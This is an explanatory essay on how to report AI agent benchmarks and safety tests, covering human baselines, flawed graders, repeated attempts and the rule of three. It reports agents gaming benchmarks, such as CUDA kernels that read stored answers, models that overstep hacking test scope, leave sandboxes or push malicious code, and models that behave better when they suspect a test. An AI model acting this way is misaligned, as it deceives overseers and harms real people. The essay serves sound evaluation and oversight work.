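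The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3%.

This design avoids many of the problems with the other human baselines, because the freelancers used their own tools, worked at their own pace and mostly had a client to satisfy. But each project includes the work of only one professional or team. That work is probably better than average, since freelancers chose which past projects to offer and the researchers discarded many of them. The human score is 100% by definition, because the benchmark compares everything with that one piece of work. Nobody has measured how often a second freelancer would match the first. If it were 70% of the time, an agent that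 scored 41% would be much closer to an ordinary professional than it appears.

A high score would also not mean that agents could take over whole jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this benchmark and two others are too self-contained to show that AI can automate a profession.

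### What to report about the people

Readers can interpret very different human baselines if they know how the researchers obtained them, but papers often omit this. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit.

One of these benchmarks, V\*, asks about small details in large images, and its published human score is 98.95%. When Kang and colleagues tested people on a sample of its questions, they scored 61% at best, possibly because the details were too small to see at the size shown. Without a full description of the original testers' procedure, others can't tell what caused the difference, even if those testers were careful.

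*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has a short list of requirements for human baselines that would also suit tests of agents. The report must give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It must also describe the testing conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the AI's test. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI's, the report must justify the choice. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of reference.

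These items make it easier to compare the four baselines.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | MAI-DxO | TasteVal | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Members of the public | Generalist physicians | Experienced AI researchers | Professionals, mostly freelancers |
| People per task | About 10 | About 14 | At least 2 | Usually 1 |
| What they went without | Notepad, code tools | Search, AI, online sources | AI help with experiments | Nothing |
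| Time | Up to 30 minutes | No limit, 12 minutes on average | Up to 120 hours | Own pace, median 11.5 hours |
| Figure used | Median of those who finished | Average | Best attempt | The finished work itself |

The refund vendor could report its human baseline in a few sentences: "Five of the shop's refund staff, each with at least a year's experience, handled all 100 requests during paid shifts. They had the policy manual and their usual software, but couldn't ask a supervisor, though they normally would. They got 90% right on average, with individual scores from 78% to 97%."

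The range matters because five people are a small sample. Their scores have a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so the standard error of their average is 7.3 / √5, or about 3.3 points. The new agent's 3-point lead over the average employee could easily be due to which five people were on shift.

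## Choosing the metric and checking that the score was earned

A fair comparison can still mislead if the metric measures less than the claim covers. The refund vendor's grader checks only whether the right amount of money moved. Handling a refund request also includes verifying the customer's identity and explaining a refusal, but an agent that did neither would get the same score as one that did both.

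### From "does software engineering" to "passes these tests"

Claims that a model can do software engineering have often relied on SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks come from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects and programmers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some failed before the original fix and should now pass, and the others check that everything else still works. The patch succeeds if it passes them all.

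The claim therefore shrinks in several steps.

| Claim | What it no longer covers |
|---|---|
| Does software engineering | |
| Fixes reported problems | Deciding what to build, designing it, running it |
| Fixes old problems in 12 Python projects | Other languages, companies' private code |
| Writes patches that pass the tests for those problems | Whether the people in charge of the code would accept the patch |

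In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. They decided whether to merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers are evidently inconsistent, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

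The adjusted scores were on average 24 points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Either way, the maintainers would have rejected about half or more of the patches that passed the tests. They often objected to the style of the code, but some patches broke other parts of the project or didn't fix the problem at all. The choice of metric also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing patches (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

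METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study is from 2025 and later ones may well do better, so "half" is not a current rate.

Benchmark designers can turn some of a reviewer's demands into tests. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) has one test for the fault and another for a project requirement. It also includes a sample patch that passes the first test but fails the second, which confirms that the two measure different things.

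### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen an older set of tasks, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of solving the problem. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

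These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 tasks outside the audit are all sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which means that some of the tasks or solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it got the setting from training data about a later version of the software. With some prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce original fixes or task wording for at least some tasks. A higher score may therefore partly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

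The tests thus accept patches that maintainers would refuse and reject some patches that solve the problem as described. These errors won't necessarily cancel out, since they affect different tasks and may favour different models.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. A model might pass others by guessing or remembering a requirement that the task doesn't state.

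OpenAI may have had an interest in retiring SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, as METR notes. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check and was just as critical of the benchmark it had recommended.

### One metric for a paper with several aims

Scientific work is even harder to reduce to one number. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, turned 90 papers from Nature-family journals into tasks for coding agents. An agent receives the data but not the paper's method, and tries to match or beat the published result. To compare tasks that use very different measures, the benchmark computes

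*g* = (agent's result − published result) / |published result|,

with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better. A *g* of 0.1 means that the agent beat the paper by 10%.

For each dataset, *g* uses only one primary metric, although the paper may have had several aims. Suppose a paper presents a method for combining cell measurements from different laboratories, which has to remove differences caused by the equipment while preserving real differences between the cells. If the primary metric covers only the first aim, an agent can beat the paper by removing the real differences too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some large positive scores may arise in this way, and that some tasks cover only part of the original paper. A high score supports the claim that an agent beat the published result on this metric, but not the much stronger claim that it did better science.

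The choice of average also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 has the best median of the 12 models, 0.7% below the published results, but its mean is 454% below them. Ranked by mean, it comes sixth and the older Claude Opus 4.6 comes first. A few tasks with very low scores cause this difference. If the published error is 0.01 and the agent's is 0.11, *g* is −10, which outweighs dozens of near misses. Wang and colleagues therefore rank models by the share of tasks on which they match or clearly beat the paper. Opus 4.7 matched or beat the paper on 47.8% of tasks but beat it by more than 10% on only 17.8%, so the result still depends heavily on the threshold.

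### Other ways to narrow a metric

Several common choices appear in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI mostly discloses them in a label or a footnote.

| Choice | Example in the launch post | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of tasks | The "offline set" of OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer | How the agent does on tasks that need the internet |
| Partial credit | The same test, with "partial score" | How many tasks the agent finished |
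| Several attempts | Success "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench | How often one attempt is enough |
| Time | No six-hour limit on ExploitGym, a test of attacking software | How many tasks the agent finishes in six hours |
| Cost | Score tables without a price per task | Whether the result is worth paying for |

None of these choices is wrong in itself. OpenAI says removing the time limit made little difference because its models work fast enough. For OSWorld, it reports the time as well as the score. Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes.

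Partial credit can change what a score means. Suppose a refund has four steps, and an agent always completes the first three but never sends the money. It scores 75% with partial credit and 0% without it. The 75% is useful to an engineer who wants to know where the agent gets stuck, but no customer gets a refund.

### Repeated attempts

If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, it succeeds on all *k* attempts with probability *p*^*k*. For an agent with *p* = 70%, increasing *k* raises a score that counts at least one success and lowers a score that requires success on every attempt.

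| Attempts | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 24% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 6% |

Attempts at the same task are seldom independent. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports results for one attempt and for four. The last column shows the four-attempt score expected from the single-attempt score if attempts were independent.

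| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts | Prediction for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

Both models solved fewer tasks within four attempts than they would have if the attempts were independent, so they fail some tasks repeatedly. The evidence is thin for Astra, because 0.8% of a 125-task benchmark would be a single task. It is strong for Sol, which left 31% of tasks unsolved, when independent attempts would have left about 4%. A customer who ran Sol four times to make up for its 55.9% single-attempt success rate would have paid mostly to repeat the same failures.

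The two published figures still don't show how reliable Astra is. Suppose one agent always solves 70% of the tasks and solves each of the others on 60% of its attempts. It scores 88.0% on one attempt and 99.2% within four, and it solves 74% of the tasks on all four attempts. Another agent never solves 0.8% of the tasks and solves each of the others on 88.7% of its attempts. It has the same two scores, but solves only 61% of the tasks on all four attempts. To tell the agents apart, a reader needs the number of successes on each task, or at least the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeded.

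When failures cluster on a few tasks, an agent is more consistent on the rest than it would be if its runs were independent. The refund agent succeeds on 65% of its runs. If those runs were independent, it would succeed three times in a row on 27% of requests, but it did so on 50%.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Even a carefully chosen metric is no use if agents can score well without the ability it is meant to measure. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues splits this problem into task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task.

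The do-nothing program that passed 38% of *τ*-bench's airline tasks shows a lack of task validity, since it contains no information about airline tickets. The boundary between task validity and outcome validity is not very sharp, however. Zhu and colleagues also list this fault under the checks for outcome validity, because the grader accepts an unchanged database as proof that the agent understood the rules. An agent that outputs the entire database passes 40%, because on a few tasks the grader only checks that the right words appear somewhere in the answer.

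Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The team also measured the effect of some faults.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
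| KernelBench (fast code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement | Share of correct programs 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores wrong extra text and accepts some empty answers | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

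These effects are of two kinds. The SWE-Lancer figure shows what an agent could gain by cheating, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that any published score was obtained that way. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from checking the work of actual agents. Anyone who reports a known fault should state whether the number is a worst case or a measured error.

Researchers can also measure the effect of repairing a benchmark. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, gave agents credit for one kind of attack whenever the word "SLEEP" appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run. This flaw had inflated scores by 32.5%.

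### How much a shortcut can add

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for such faults in transcripts, the full records of what agents did. They use the term protocol validity for the requirement that an agent can earn its score only by using the intended ability. To show that a shortcut misled readers, an auditor must show that it was available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An answer file that the agent could have opened but didn't is no reason to reject a score. Some graders give credit even when the agent has done nothing, and then the score is wrong even though the agent didn't cheat.

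They define the inflation as

*G* = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it,

on a scale where 1 is full marks, and could calculate it for five cases.

| Benchmark | What happened | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | An empty submission got full marks | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the grading | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback during the run gave away the answer | 0.835 |
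| MLS-Bench, a constructed test | The order of the variables showed which caused which | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Agents found the source paper and copied from it | 0.447 |

These numbers show how much a shortcut can inflate a score, but not how inflated scores are overall. Shao and colleagues could calculate *G* only where they had both a shortcut and a trustworthy score without it. They built one of the five cases themselves, and two come from another team's account of faults it found while constructing its benchmark. Because all five cases involve a known shortcut, their average would likely overstate the inflation in a typical score.

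The wider audit doesn't give an overall rate either. It covered 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks and found misleading scores in 67% of successful Frontier Science runs and in 24 of 36 AutoLab runs. The rate was no more than 22% for any other benchmark, and several had no misleading scores. For five benchmarks, the team examined only transcripts that already looked suspicious. The team used a language model to detect misleading scores, and it missed 9 of 38 cases of copying in a sample that people had also labelled by hand.

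Many of the shortcuts involved ordinary actions such as searching the web or saving a result for later. In one speed test, the program ran twice on the same inputs, first to warm up and then to be timed. An agent's program stored its answers during the warm-up, so the timer measured only how fast it could look them up. Storing answers is good programming practice, and a reviewer who saw only the code might have approved it.

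### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on Nvidia's chips. According to Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025), the company promised "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use.

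Even before anyone questioned the measurements, the headline figure was far above the typical results in the technical report. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the agent on KernelBench's 250 tasks. On 186 of them, its best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's own, and the median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times. Across all 250 tasks, the median was 1.34 times. The abstract gave the 1.52 figure and mentioned speed-ups of 50 times or more on some operations.

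Then a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they were cheating. KernelBench left the correct answer in the chip's memory, so a kernel could get a very fast time by reading the answer instead of doing the calculation. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's correction, in which Sakana said that the system had found a way to avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", along with other exploits. Sakana apologized to its readers for the oversight, strengthened its tests and promised a revised paper.

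In their September revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the agent on 200 KernelBench tasks. Its average speed-up was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Only ten false speed-ups of 60 times among 200 tasks would add about 3 to the mean, but would hardly move the median. The 1.49 can't be compared directly with the 1.52 in the first report, which is a median for an older version of the agent on a different selection of tasks.

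Sakana's correction was quick and fairly frank, and the revised paper gives the figures with and without the faulty tasks, which readers need. The company had also released its kernels, so an outsider could find the fault within days. But it has since replaced its announcement with the revised paper's abstract, which mentions "exploitable loopholes" in existing benchmarks without saying that Sakana's own results had depended on them.

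The released kernels also remain in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had to check Sakana's kernels for cheating before it could compare its own agent with Sakana's. For each task, it took the fastest kernel labelled correct and moved on to the next fastest if that one failed the check.

A surprisingly good score is a reason to check before publishing. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside reports that one of its models improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have topped the leaderboard. The model hadn't improved in the same way on other benchmarks, so the staff suspected a shortcut and found one.

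### What the refund vendor would disclose

The vendor can't build a perfect grader, but it can say what the score covers and how far wrong it might be.

| Item | What the vendor writes |
|---|---|
| From metric to claim | The score is the share of runs that ended with the right amount of money moved. It supports the claim that the agent can process this shop's refunds. It says nothing about identity checks or politeness |
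| Attempts | 65% per attempt; 50% of requests succeeded three times out of three |
| Tasks excluded | We wrote 112 requests and removed 12 before testing because they were not in English |
| Score for doing nothing | 30% |
| Transcript review | Two employees read 60 of the 195 successful transcripts, drawn at random. In 9 of them, the agent had not checked the customer's identity |
| Known faults and their effect | The grader ignores identity checks. Counting these runs as failures would lower the score by about 10 points, give or take 5 |

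The last estimate is based on the reviewers finding the fault in 9 of 60 successful transcripts, or 15%. Removing 15% of the successes lowers a 65% score by about 10 points. Reading every transcript would remove the uncertainty, but most readers only need to know that the figure is closer to 55% than to 65%.

Even if the reviewers had found no faults, the vendor couldn't say that the fault never occurs. When a random sample of *n* transcripts contains no faults, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 transcripts. The vendor should therefore report how many transcripts the reviewers read.

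The reviewers should also read some of the failures, because a strict grader may have rejected good work, as happened on CORE-Bench. Zhu and colleagues also suggest examining odd patterns. If agents keep failing at easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only at hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

A company with thousands of transcripts will probably have a language model read most of them. It should have people check a sample of the model's verdicts and publish how often they disagreed with the model. The sample should include transcripts that the model cleared, because checking only the flagged ones would not reveal the cases it missed.

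## Reporting safety claims

The refund vendor also wants to tell shops that its agent is safe. It might claim that the agent lacks the skill to break into a payment system, or that the agent never sends money to the wrong person. The evidence for such claims is a series of tests in which nothing bad happened. The agent may be safe, or the vendor may not have tested it hard enough or often enough to find out.

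### A weak test can hide a dangerous ability

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, partly to decide which safeguards they need. A low score can justify a quicker and cheaper release, so a company that hopes to show its model can't plan a cyberattack has little reason to test thoroughly. It can try one prompt and stop when the model fails. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance, and a low score means little without a description of that effort.

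A test can also be too easy to show that a model has improved. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes such a case. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether models can find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and its new model o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format where they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have had a ceiling that hid the difference. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report, so OpenAI's use of the easier one does not imply an intent to mislead.

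Testers often remove a model's safeguards first, so that they don't mistake refusals for inability. This usually makes sense, but it doesn't guarantee the highest score. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, mentions two tests on which o1 scored better with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the extra training that removed them had damaged the model.

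Reporting the best of several runs makes a product look better than it usually is, but it is the cautious choice for a dangerous ability, because an attacker may need only one good set of instructions. STREAM lets developers choose which statistic to report, but suggests that the average and the maximum will usually be the most informative.

### What clean runs can rule out

Suppose the vendor runs its agent 100 times and it never pays the wrong person. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

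(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong payments this would allow in 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. A vendor that found one wrong payment in 3,000 runs could therefore claim a rate below 0.16%, which is much better evidence of safety than no wrong payments in 100 runs. The result with no failures sounds better, so readers need the number of runs as well as the number of failures.

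The runs also have to be varied. If the vendor ran ten requests ten times each, and the agent treats a given request much the same way every time, the vendor has closer to ten independent results than 100, and the limit is about 26%.

A short clean record proves little, as a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested models' hacking skills with internet access switched on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%), and that these actions affected real people and organizations. Forkast reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found such actions in 10 of them. The other six models therefore had one bad run in 79, by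 GPT-5.6 Sol, and as a group they clearly did better than Mythos 5. But if they shared the runs equally, each had about 13, and 13 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 21%. A clean record for any one of them would be only borderline evidence that it behaved better than Mythos 5.

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a share *d* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes about 3/(*d* × *n*). The language model that Shao and colleagues used to find copying missed 9 of 38 known cases, so *d* was about 0.76. With that detection rate, 100 runs with no detected failures would give an upper limit of about 3.9%. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds for the same reason.

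Searches can also miss whole batches of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three cases in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company later found a fourth case in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then screened 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no further case of similar severity. A claim that no other cases were found is much more convincing when the report includes figures like these.

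A rate can also be very low because of the unit chosen. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that one kind of unwanted behaviour by Mythos 5.1 appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model). An agent may produce 200 responses during one long task. If the behaviour were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per response would affect about 2% of such tasks.

### From test runs to real use

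Even 3,000 clean runs support a claim only about requests like those in the test. The refund vendor's simulated customers ask for refunds in ways its engineers thought of. A fraudster will try wordings that nobody at the company imagined and will reuse any that works. The failure rate under attack could then be far higher than in the test.

The version sold may also differ from the version tested. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A failure rate measured on one could be wrong for the other.

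Safety tests can make an agent look worse than it is in ordinary use. Testers often choose situations in which a model is more likely to misbehave, because ordinary ones would produce too few failures to study. A 3% failure rate in such a test doesn't mean that 3% of customers will have a problem.

### Three published results

OpenAI included two prominent safety results in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reported Anthropic's figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Those figures come from a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain an agent.

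| Result | Baseline | Metric | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | Cases in which the model went beyond the target it was authorised to attack | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra: 2.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 22.0%; Claude Fable 5.1: 9.5%; Claude Opus 5: 11.5%; Claude Fable 5: 18.3% | Misbehaviour on an internal test of computer use | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Claude Mythos 5: 39% | Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Anthropic |

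OpenAI built the test behind the 0% figure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether it attacks something it shouldn't. The post doesn't give the number of runs, but the results table has a row that appears to show the same test, with 0.0% for Astra and 48.2% for Sol. The smallest number of runs that could produce 48.2% is 56 (27 out of 56), so Sol probably had at least that many. If Astra also had only 56 runs, zero attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of about 5%.

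Astra is clearly better than Sol on this test, even with so few runs. But 48% is a very poor score to beat, and a customer cares more about how often Astra will overstep. OpenAI says that Sol ran without its production safeguards but leaves readers to assume the same of Astra. It also doesn't disclose whether Astra trained on similar tasks. Training on them would be sensible, but the 0% would then be weaker evidence of how Astra behaves in situations unlike the Hugging Face break-in. The row is blank for every rival, so it can't support OpenAI's broader claim that Astra misbehaves less than other companies' models.

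The computer-use test does include rivals' models. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour and ran every model in the same generic harness, without the extra protections its customers normally get. This is a reasonable way to compare models, though OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the companies' own safeguards and computer tools still differed.

The comparison is less useful for judging complete products. With OpenAI's automatic review of the agent's actions switched on, Sol's rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. OpenAI published no equivalent figures for the Claude models with Anthropic's protections, so a buyer can't tell which product misbehaves least.

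The choice of tasks could also have affected the ranking, and OpenAI doesn't say which model's mistakes it used to choose them. If it picked tasks on which Sol had already misbehaved, Sol's score would overstate its failure rate on new tasks of the same kind, making the other models look better by comparison. OpenAI again gives no run counts.

The size of Anthropic's improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, which is 92% less often than Mythos 5 (39%) but only slightly less often than Opus 5.5 (3.3%). A few dozen scenarios per model would be enough to detect the first difference, but Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 per model to detect the second. A fair summary is that Mythos 5.2 is about as good as Opus 5.5 on this test, and that both are far better than Mythos 5.

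Each company tested its own model here. METR (2026) reviewed Mythos 5.2 before its release but assessed the model's ability to do AI research, so the review doesn't confirm the sandbox figures.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs in one test.

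A clean safety record is much harder to interpret when the agent often considered that it might be in a test. The agent may not have believed this, and it may have behaved normally even if it did. Suppose an agent has 100 clean runs and considered the possibility in 96 of them. If the thought had no effect on its behaviour, all 100 runs count, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 3%. If the thought changed its behaviour completely, only the other four runs show how it acts with customers who don't make it suspect a test, and the upper limit is 53%. The vendor can't tell where the limit lies between 3% and 53% without measuring the effect.

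*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of whether awareness of being tested made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs of this awareness in the transcripts of its behavioural audit. Awareness appeared to shape a real choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

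Models probably behave better when they are aware of being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, summarises experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. Safety scores therefore probably err on the favourable side, though nobody can infer the size of the effect in one model from its size in another.

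A developer can't solve the problem by discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Apollo Research (2026) points out that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently in use, and argues that outside testers therefore need access to models' internal workings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. After the incident with Mythos 5, newer models behaved better in follow-up work by AISI and Anthropic. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports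 that the two organizations disagree on whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

A model's belief that it is being tested is a weaker reason to discount a bad result than a good one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

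A developer should publish how often its model showed signs of awareness that it was being tested, how it looked for those signs, and the failure rates with and without them. That comparison is imperfect because an unrealistic scenario may both reveal the test and give the model less incentive to misbehave. Rerunning the same scenarios with the awareness suppressed would provide better evidence.

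### STREAM

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, wrote a checklist for analysing AI companies' reports of tests for chemical, biological and similar dangers. In 2025, he and seven colleagues from organizations including METR and SecureBio turned it into STREAM. They revised their drafts using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two real reports, so that the team could clarify the wording.

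STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting its minimum requirement, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts. Like CONSORT, STREAM rates only the reporting, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model.

Righetti and his colleagues expect STREAM to extend easily to areas such as cybersecurity. Most of it would also suit reports on agents, with some changes for claims about behaviour.

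| STREAM group | What the report must state | What to add or change for an agent safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability tested, the danger it could lead to, and any score that would rule the danger in or out | The harmful action, and the failure rate the developer would consider too high |
| Test and grading | Number and type of questions, and how people or models graded the answers | Number of distinct situations, and the share of known failures that the grader catches |
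| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and attempts | Nothing; STREAM already asks for the harness and environment in agent tests |
| Performance | Average or maximum score, uncertainty and number of runs | Failures and runs as whole numbers, with an upper limit |
| Baseline | Human results, or another point of comparison | An earlier version, or the error rate of staff doing the same work |
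| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, disagreements, and the time available to consider the results | Nothing |

The checklist has no item on whether the agent recognises that it is being tested, which is a serious gap for claims about behaviour. A safety report on an agent would need to include one.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. Reporting on individual tests was less complete. The best-reported test for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

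Some of the omissions would have been easy to fix. For example, Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. (The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors Gemini.) Google's chart showed a modest improvement over its earlier models, but the comparison with experts matters more for judging the danger.

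These results are dated and come from a small sample, which was better than average because Reed and colleagues chose companies with unusually detailed reports. All three researchers also helped to create STREAM, though they let the companies comment on the assessments before finalising them.

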